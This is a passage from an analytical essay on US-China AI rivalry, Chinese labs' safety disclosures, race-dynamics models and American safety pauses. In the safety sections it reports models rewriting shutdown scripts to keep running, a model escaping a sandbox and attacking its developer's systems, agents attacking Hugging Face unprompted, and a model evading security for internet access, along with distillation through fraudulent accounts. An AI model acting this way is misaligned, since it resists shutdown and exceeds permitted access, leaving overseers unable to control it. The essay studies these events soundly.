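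The disagreement over open weights is only partly national. Kyle Chan's *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) describes a contest of "open innovation versus closed control". Yet two American companies, Nvidia and Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by a former OpenAI executive, also publish open models, while Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. Commercial position explains much of the disagreement. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that in July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and all open. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models at higher prices, so they have a financial reason to stress the dangers of open ones.

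American executives can also disagree with their government more openly. Chhabra told the senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough. Nine months after Trump approved H200 sales to China, Amodei asked the US government to stop selling powerful chips there. Chinese executives can't easily do the same, so their silence on a policy, such as the limits on importing those chips, is weaker evidence of what they think.

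### The distillation accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of secretly using Claude to train their models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 such accounts at the same time.

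| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, coding, control of computers |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, although it was the most famous of the three. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much each model gained. One technique attributed to DeepSeek was to have Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which might improve a model more per exchange than ordinary coding help.

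Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. But Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that in the same month OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access limits. That makes a simple mistake by Anthropic less likely, although OpenAI also competes with the Chinese companies.

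None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, covered the accusation. O'Brien reported that by July the Chinese government was calling such claims "groundless". Moonshot said that Kimi K3 owed its gains mainly to original architecture, but K3 was a later model and the statement did not address the alleged false accounts. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over where theft ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic accepts that distillation is often legitimate, and its complaint was about false accounts and use by competitors.

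The accusation of distillation changed how the American side interpreted Chinese success. Good Chinese models had looked like evidence that the chip controls were failing. Anthropic replied that these models depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American ones, and that taking them on such a scale required advanced chips. In its view, distillation therefore strengthened the case for controls. By this reasoning, the controls are justified whether Chinese models fall behind or keep up. Testing the argument would require measuring how much distillation adds. Chan considers distillation a real problem but thinks K3 was too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain its success.

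In its May paper, Anthropic called distillation "systematic industrial espionage" that let Chinese laboratories "free-ride" on American research. Liang had used almost the same word in 2024 to criticise Chinese companies for building on published Western work without adding to it. Anthropic was instead describing the secret use of a product it had refused to sell to Chinese laboratories, but the accusation is still more embarrassing for DeepSeek because the company has claimed to stand for originality.

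Many Chinese commentators think American companies that complain about Chinese AI are using security as an excuse to protect their business. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the *Global Times* in September that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese access to American models to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage. In the same article, Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that being seen as "strategic infrastructure" raises a company's valuation. His point could also apply to DeepSeek, which has a reputation as a national champion.

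Each side also cites people from the other's country to support its own case. People's Daily Online quoted the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. Anthropic cited Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages as proof that US export controls work. It added that the people in China who call the controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media. In the US, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* had already suggested in January 2025 that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress.

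Each side conflates the other's companies with its government. Lehane called DeepSeek state-controlled although it had no known state investor, and Stan observed that the Chinese commerce ministry treated Amodei's personal essay as though it were White House policy.

### Do the quotations create the symmetry?

The similarities above show that leaders on both sides use national framing, but not how often they do so. Individual quotations can't establish that an argument is typical, and picking the most nationalist lines from each group can make any two groups sound alike.

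The occasions differ too. Lehane and Chhabra were addressing the American government about China, while the Chinese statements come mostly from interviews, conferences and investor meetings that covered many other subjects. The *Global Times* counted 12 mentions of China in Amodei's September essay. Wu named China three times in his 2025 speech, and Moonshot didn't name it when it launched K3. These counts come from a policy essay, a keynote speech and a product announcement, so they are weak evidence of which company is the most nationalist.

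Selective evidence can also hide similarities. Chinese companies' requests to their government mostly stay private, and English-language newsletters tend to translate the passages that interest readers who follow US-China relations. The American sample is also narrow. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese models and would gain from restrictions on them. Nvidia wants to sell chips to Chinese companies, so it has the opposite interest.

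In a fair study, researchers would choose the speakers and dates before reading the statements. They would compare statements from similar occasions, such as product launches, count those that never mention a country, and read the Chinese ones in the original. For the American half, they could start with the public submissions for the 2025 AI plan. Just Security surveyed responses from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many other organisations, which all wrote to the same office by the same deadline. But the government had asked how to strengthen American leadership, so respondents had reason to answer in national terms.

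Documents for investors would make a better comparison. Zhipu has published a prospectus and share-sale announcements, and Axios reported in July 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. If the American companies wrote much less about defeating China in their investor documents than in their policy papers, that would suggest they had been tailoring their message to officials. Zhipu's documents became more patriotic after it went public.

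## Safety practice in the Chinese companies

Anthropic argued that closely matched American and Chinese companies would feel more pressure to release models without proper precautions. If so, the effect should show in how the Chinese companies test, safeguard, publish and delay their models. Since 2024 they have made many safety commitments but published little about their safety work, although DeepSeek began to disclose more in late 2026.

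### Promises made in 2024

In May 2024 Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish a framework setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Zhipu missed the deadline.

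In December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of safety commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find serious threats, and to be open about what their models can and can't do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that the pledges closely resembled those made in Seoul, although their sponsors presented them as a Chinese initiative. The companies had still adopted foreign ideas about safety. Both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments are voluntary.

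### What the companies publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including all four companies, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results by the day of launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

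A minor variant of a small model counts as much as a flagship in these percentages, so a company that tested its strongest models carefully could still score badly. The number of results available at launch is more worrying, because outsiders who learn of a problem only after launch may be too late to object to the release of the weights.

Some companies may test without telling anyone. In September 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for extreme risks. The report relied on unnamed sources and didn't establish what the evaluation covered or when it took place. Experts told the newspaper that Chinese companies keep such results private because officials are wary of AI's dangers and bad news could hurt market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore nonprofit on AI governance, said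 American companies publish risk reports partly to help them raise money. If she is right, a Chinese company's silence about testing is weaker evidence of carelessness than an American company's.

The best-known safety grades depend on what companies disclose. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, covered nine companies in July, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud but not Moonshot. Seven outside reviewers used 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied mostly on public documents, along with a questionnaire that Zhipu completed. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't respond to it, and neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral.

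The weakest category across the industry was existential safety, which covers a company's plans for keeping highly capable AI under control. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D in this category. The other five companies all got an F, and each got a D or D-plus for governance. Three of the five were Chinese (Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) and two were American (xAI and Meta), so nationality alone doesn't explain the low grades.

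### Tests of DeepSeek's model

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, for a public evaluation, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which came out on 26 November 2026. They agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the August version of V4 Pro with and without guardrails, the extra safety filters that a company can run around a model. It compared this version with DeepSeek's April version, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

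The evaluators found V4 Pro less dangerous than the best open and closed models in all five areas they tested:

- **Cyberattacks:** The model could help a user find and exploit weaknesses, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- **Biology:** It beat human baselines on some tests and might help someone troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA sequences.
- **Chemistry:** It had substantial knowledge, though other models did better on hazardous compounds.
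- **Manipulation:** Its covert attempts were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoided persuading people on harmful topics more often than before, but still clearly less often than the other models.
- **Loss of control:** It showed limited ability to copy or improve itself. Without guardrails, however, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases, which kept it running. With guardrails, the figure was 12%.

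The shutdown figures are hard to interpret because the model often recognised standard tests of this kind as tests, and it might behave differently in ordinary use. But Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) covered October tests in which Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, also found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down. That model too had stronger safety controls than earlier versions.

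V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers kept adapting their attempts to get round its refusals. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the area. With them switched on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open models, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without DeepSeek's guardrails.

### Government tests of Kimi

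British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 and reported their results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot published its weights. One test measured whether a model could turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

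Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was much more capable. On 8 December 2026, the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, which compared the two models on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). Kimi performed about as well as the Anthropic model, which dates from June. No open model had reached that level before, though neither model completed the hardest range. The Kimi weights had been public for five weeks when the report was published.

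The institute had estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattacks, and the new result suggests that this gap has broadly held. Defenders can use that time to study what closed models can do and prepare before open models catch up. But Chinese companies also treat cyber capabilities as a selling point, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3.

In November the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models could behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations like these might miss. That is possible, but it is also true of other models whose training outsiders can't inspect. The committee also had a competitive aim, since its first recommendation was to build an American alternative to the Chinese models.

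### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

On 3 December, a week after Concordia AI's report, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek will run tests without guardrails, since outsiders will be able to run the model that way.

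The policy then places the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk. The red lines in the table are levels of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against the red lines, measures to reduce the risk, approval by the ethics committee |
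| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Written evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, approval by the ethics committee |

Judging each area separately is sensible, because a model with average scores overall could still be unusually good at biology. But the tiers depend on what other companies have already released. If a competitor publishes a dangerous model, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek falls into L1, which has the lightest checks. DeepSeek could, for instance, put a model just below Kimi K3.1 Pro's level in L1 for cyberattacks. The reasoning is that a second such model adds little danger once the first is available. But when companies compete by publishing weights, each release loosens the checks on the next.

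Concordia AI found V4 Pro weaker than the best open models in every area, so it would apparently have been an L1 model in all of them, and the stricter rules would not have delayed it.

DeepSeek's ethics committee will have at least seven members, drawn from teams such as management, safety, law and product, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek can choose whether to invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the company will keep the staff who evaluate a model separate from those who manage its release. It will rely on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margins. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (roughly, "DeepSeek issues AI risk policy; its strongest models face stricter review before open-sourcing"), Liu (2026) doubted that companies would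 keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

The policy requires future model cards to say which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish, and outsiders will be able to check this part. It would be better evidence if DeepSeek withheld a model that it could have sold or used to attract attention.

MiniMax, which isn't one of the four companies, restricted its new M4 model the same week. Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that M4 had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and attacked the company's own systems during testing. MiniMax limited some of M4's abilities in the public version and said it would offer them separately to a small number of approved Chinese research institutions. Claims like these also advertise a model's power, but they show that a Chinese developer can withhold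 some of a model's abilities from the public. In this case, the company restricted access along national lines.

### Why published weights raise the stakes

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add a filter, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot do any of this for copies that other people run, and those people can remove the refusals it trained into the model. The company therefore has to make the important safety decisions before publication.

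Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before it published the weights, and to K3.1 Pro for 12. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk thought the first delay might mean the laboratories were thinking more about risk. But Moonshot also had a good commercial reason to wait, because it was the only seller of the model during that time. It is unclear whether the company used either delay for safety tests.

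A large model's size gives some protection against misuse. In the same ChinaTalk discussion, Aqib Zakaria cited an estimate that running a model as large as K3 takes about a dozen specialised processors and a couple of million dollars. That would stop most amateurs but not a well-funded criminal group or a government.

Published weights can also help defenders. Graylin and colleagues describe an incident in the summer of 2026 involving an OpenAI model and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after a closed American model refused their requests for help. A policy against open weights would have removed that option. DeepSeek similarly argues that defenders can run open models on their own machines and build new safety tools from them.

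Alibaba keeps some of its flagship models closed, which lets it correct them later. Laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the choice to keep them closed was a business decision, so the safety benefit seems accidental.

### How leaders and staff talk about danger

ChinaTalk observed that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang Wenfeng's four-hour meeting with investors. His talk of restraint was about business. The transcript is unconfirmed, but faulty speech recognition is much more likely to garble a number than to remove a whole subject. A better excuse for the omission is that the investors wanted to know about chips and revenue, and evidently didn't ask about danger either.

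Others at DeepSeek have said more. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher, told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He warned that AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and said that technology companies would need to act as defenders. The government organised the event, so the subject isn't forbidden. But Chen was talking about jobs, not about AI that people can't control. The December 2026 policy went further by including the possibility that people could lose the ability to guide, modify or shut down a model.

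Moonshot's Yang Zhilin is best known on AI safety for saying that fear shouldn't halt progress. During a visit in the spring of 2026, some of his technicians told China Chatbot that AI safety research was "overrated". They said they had so little compute that they saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence. One was more worried about the job market than about human extinction.

Ottinger, who was on the same trip, said she had the feeling that developers would make models "exactly as safe as is required by law" and wouldn't think beyond that. China Chatbot's writer met only a few people at each company and couldn't tell how typical they were. Graylin and colleagues heard much the same from more senior people in July, which makes the impression more credible. They found that the laboratories generally treated safety as compliance, and that loss of control was largely absent from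 their priorities.

One of China Chatbot's own examples shows that "no safer" is too strong. A developer who trained AI agents said the hardest problem was stopping them from hacking websites. The team had written its own safety framework, drawing on the work of METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. Technicians had worked on such problems for months before Chinese regulators issued guidance on agents. These developers had gone beyond the official guidance for a practical reason, since an agent that hacks websites is a faulty product.

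### Possible causes

If regulation were the main cause, companies would test thoroughly for what the rules cover and do little about other risks. Much of the evidence fits this. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that officials understand safety mainly as security and control of information, and pay little attention to chemical or biological misuse. China Chatbot found that DeepSeek's models moved closer to the Party's positions after the leadership endorsed the company, so developers do adjust their models when officials care.

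China also has capable evaluators, but they lack power over the companies. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically able evaluator. He found little public evidence that it can legally require companies to let it test their models before release, and it also develops competing models. ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang suspects that the internet regulator knows more about new models than its formal procedures suggest, because it stays in close contact with the companies.

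Regulation explains DeepSeek's policy less well, since Liu describes it as a commitment the company set for itself. The company may have been responding to Xi's call in July for AI to remain under human control. It may also have been responding to foreign rules, since the policy's four risk areas closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also uses the term "systemic risk".

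A shortage of compute is a more plausible reason for doing little long-term safety research, which competes with new models for the same chips, than for cutting corners on testing. Many people in the laboratories blame scarce compute, and several told Graylin and colleagues that American chip restrictions make AI less safe because a company short of chips will test less carefully. This argument is convenient for anyone who wants the export controls lifted. If scarcity were the main reason, better-supplied companies would be noticeably more careful, but China Chatbot found that laboratories with plenty of compute also leave problems until later. Scarcity also can't explain why a company would keep a finished test secret, and Concordia AI was able to evaluate V4 Pro from outside through DeepSeek's programming interface.

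Commercial pressure should lead companies to launch first and test later, except when customers or investors reward caution. Zakaria pointed out that a company needs to earn money from each model before the next one replaces it, and every week of delay reduces what it can earn. The shortage of test results at launch is consistent with this. So is DeepSeek's new openness, because an outside evaluation may reassure foreign customers and future shareholders. But American companies are under commercial pressure too, so this pressure can explain a difference between the countries only if customers and investors in the two countries reward disclosure differently, as Sun suggested.

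Chinese developers may also see AI as an ordinary technology, like the internet, which a country should spread widely and keep secure. In that case they would worry about jobs, fraud and hacking but not about losing control of AI. The Moonshot technicians and Chen's warning fit this description. Graylin and colleagues also found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". But Liang and Eddie Wu fit this description poorly, because both expect AI to improve itself.

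National framing has the least direct evidence as a cause of carelessness about safety. If it were a cause, the companies that used it most would take the fewest precautions, and their leaders would say that they can't wait because the Americans won't. Zhipu uses the most patriotic language of the four, yet it signed the Seoul commitments and answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. Moonshot uses some of the least, and its technicians were the ones who dismissed safety research. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Zhipu may not keep the commitments it signed. But none of the four companies' leaders is known to have cited competition with the United States as a reason to skip a safety test.

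The national contest could still affect safety indirectly. American export controls and the Chinese government's limits on foreign chips both leave Chinese companies less compute for testing. Ottinger also thought that a large American lead would make these companies more willing to release a dangerous model, because they could say that others had already done so. Similarly, DeepSeek's tiers set lighter conditions for a model below the closed frontier. The large lead that Anthropic wants for safety reasons might therefore give Chinese companies less reason to be careful.

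National rivalry can also encourage caution, because a patriotic founder has a reason to delay a release if caution brings credit to the country. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary issue as the race accelerated. In December the *Global Times* presented the restrictions at MiniMax and DeepSeek as evidence that Chinese companies act responsibly.

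## Safety decisions in the American companies

Chinese AI could affect American companies' safety decisions in several ways. A strong new Chinese model might convince a company that it has less time for testing. A Chinese founder's statement might change what the company expects its rivals to do. American officials and commentators also describe these releases and statements, and a company may respond to their descriptions even when they are wrong.

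### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of why rivals might cut precautions. In the model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

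A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can raise its payoff by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose two teams compete, with μ = 2 and *e* = 1. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2, and both teams know both capabilities. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1.0, and B could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. B's AI would then have less than a 20% chance of working, but B would prefer that to a victory by A, which is worth nothing to B. A therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead. B could then win only by giving up all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster.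 In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety level in this example is half that capability, or 0.75 for A. If neither team knows even its own capability, each reasons that a small cut in safety would change the winner only if the two were almost level, but would add danger whenever the team would have won anyway. With these numbers, both choose complete safety.

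| What the teams know | A's safety level | Risk of disaster in this race | Average risk over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 0.75 | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 70% | 42% |

A wins in every row, so the lost precautions don't change who builds the AI. Information raises the danger here because A learns that B is close behind. Information can also reduce the danger. If B's capability were only 0.4, A would know that its lead was greater than 1 and could choose complete safety. But close races are common enough that information raises the average risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, although at low μ and low enmity it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Halving *e* in this example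 cuts the average risk from 42% to 23% when both capabilities are known.

### How well the model fits

American and Chinese companies publish test scores and can try each other's products, so they are closest to the case where everyone knows everyone's capabilities. In that case, the leader's precautions depend only on its lead over the second-placed team. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, while Chinese AI models are usually further behind. The leader's nearest rival is therefore usually American. Under the model, a Chinese release won't change the leader's precautions unless it puts a Chinese company in second place.

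Extra competitors still raise the risk on average, because they make a close second place more likely. After DeepSeek released R1, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. With the same μ and *e* as before, and all capabilities known, most of the calculated risk was present before DeepSeek joined. Adding a fourth team to three raises the average risk from 53% to 61%, and adding a sixth to five raises it from 67% to 72%.

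All teams in the model have the same enmity, but in the example B's enmity forces A to cut its precautions, because B has to decide whether a dangerous victory is better than losing. Chinese founders' statements could matter here. Yang Zhilin said that achieving AGI would be a great outcome no matter who did it. If he meant American companies too, and they believed him, they would have less reason to fear that Moonshot would take extreme risks to overtake them.

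Other assumptions in the model fit the AI industry badly. The race in the model has a single winner, whereas several companies sell AI at the same time and one that falls behind can still keep customers. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but criminals can misuse a weaker AI if its weights are public. The model also treats safety purely as a disadvantage, which Amodei disputes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

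Later theoretical work is mostly more pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that hurts both sides whoever causes it. Because each side would suffer the same damage whether it moved first or was beaten, the damage doesn't affect its choice, and both race however large the catastrophe would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing also undermines the safety research meant to make a race survivable, because it leaves less time for that research at each level of capability and draws people and computing power towards making models stronger.

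*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes two dangers that a delay affects differently. The danger from having a model in use grows every month. The danger from training a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet, grows with each gain in capability. Waiting before taking the same step reduces the second danger only if the company learns something about safety in the meantime.

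### Rules that mention competitors

Two American companies have safety rules that take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its most capable models and what safeguards they need. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the real-world danger has changed. It must also judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

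The clause applies to developers from any country. OpenAI added it three months after R1, but the timing alone doesn't show that DeepSeek was the reason. Open-weight models are an obvious case for it, because users can remove the safeguards. A release like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched one of Anthropic's June models in British cyberattack tests, could lead OpenAI to consider using the clause. Any use should leave a public record, and OpenAI is not known to have announced using it in response to a Chinese model.

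OpenAI's reasoning resembles that of DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, which also sets lighter conditions for a model when a competitor has already published a stronger one. Under either policy, a company can argue that its release adds little danger. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but if the rival has almost none, OpenAI could keep the promise with very weak ones.

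Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to stop training or hold back a model if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The policy still commits Anthropic to delay, but only when it is in the lead and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

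This is close to the logic of the race model, in which a large lead lets a company be careful. Anthropic made the same point about one company pausing alone, which it said "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that was missing. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, repeated the remark in a commentary on Amodei's September essay. Both the policy's reasoning and that remark would apply even if the new front-runner were not Chinese.

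### After DeepSeek R1

The clearest sign that a Chinese release affected an American company's schedule is a post Sam Altman wrote on X on 27 January 2025. He said that R1 was impressive, that a new competitor was "invigorating", and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. He didn't say which releases or whether the company would shorten any tests.

It is unclear whether competition from DeepSeek hurried OpenAI's next releases. The company released the o3-mini model four days later, but it had announced that date in December. On 2 February it launched an agent called deep research for its highest-paying subscribers, but it did not publish the safety report until the 25th, when more subscribers got access. That delay is consistent with a rushed launch, but OpenAI did not attribute it to DeepSeek, and it was also competing with Google and Anthropic.

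President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. He framed a commercial event in national terms and encouraged companies to compete harder, but did not mention their safeguards.

Amodei responded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's recent releases made export controls on chips "even more existentially important". He also described DeepSeek's people as curious researchers who wanted to make useful technology, an impression he said he got from interviews they had given, probably Liang Wenfeng's two interviews with Waves. The interviews may have softened his tone towards DeepSeek, but they didn't change his position on the controls.

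In his interview with ChinaTalk the following month, Amodei also said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models give out dangerous information about biological weapons. He didn't think the model was seriously dangerous yet, but he urged DeepSeek to take safety more seriously. His reaction to this Chinese release was directly about safety, and he did not use it as a reason for Anthropic to lower its own standards.

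### After Kimi K3

The American reaction to Kimi K3 again focused mostly on the size of the American lead. Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, described Moonshot as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The British and American governments responded on safety, publishing their tests of K3 a week after the launch. K3 performed poorly at cyberattacks, which gave American companies less reason to panic.

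Anthropic was calling for tighter export controls that week too. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. The *South China Morning Post* published the article early on 16 July, Hong Kong time, the day K3 came out, so Anthropic had probably made its case before seeing the model. K3 was at most further evidence for a policy the company already supported.

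The US government did not loosen its demands on American companies to help them keep ahead, either. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the restrictions about two weeks before K3's launch, after the company added more safeguards. In the month of the launch, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic also called for restraint. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists their call among the forerunners of OpenAI's November proposal.

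Eight weeks after K3, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Both reasons came mainly from the American companies' own work. He brought up China when he discussed how far the slowdown could go, since he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

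### Two uses for an admission of weakness

Liang told his investors that China was 12 to 18 months behind and short of computing power, and Tang Jie said the gap might be widening. Americans could use these admissions to argue for chip controls, as Anthropic did with Chinese executives' complaints in its May 2026 paper. That paper is the most direct known case of an American laboratory using such statements in its policy work.

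The same admissions support a slower pace. If the nearest Chinese competitor is a year or more behind, American companies could spend several months on safety and still be ahead. Amodei holds both views, treating the controls as a way to gain time and safety work as the best use for it. But chip controls don't stop American companies from racing each other, so the American lead over China could grow by a year without giving Anthropic any more time relative to OpenAI.

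Amodei's estimate of the lead, 6 to 12 months, is shorter than the one attributed to Liang. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead on Amodei's estimate, but only about a tenth on Liang's. Liang's figure could therefore help anyone arguing for caution, but it is risky to rely on because it comes from the unconfirmed transcript. Tang's admission is public and easier to verify, but he gave no number, so his admission can't be used to work out how long a delay would be safe.

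American press coverage of the January 2026 summit made the speakers sound more uniformly pessimistic than they were. A reader could have concluded either that the controls had succeeded or that America had plenty of time. Neither Amodei nor Altman is known to have cited the summit as a reason for changing his company's precautions.

### The delays of autumn 2026

American companies slowed down in the autumn of 2026, when Chinese models were unusually close, which suggests that the race argument did not control their decisions. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. He said the company wanted a higher standard of alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) and better security for the model's weights. No incident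 had prompted the decision.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making AI more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay.

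OpenAI had already stopped training and testing its most capable models in September. According to Lotz, one of its internal models had got round security measures to gain unauthorised internet access. The pause came "at a real competitive cost", in words quoted by Constantin. These decisions contradict the strongest version of the race argument, which holds that no company can risk stopping alone. They are also hard to reconcile with the prediction in *Strategic Preemption* that competitors will act as if the shared danger did not exist.

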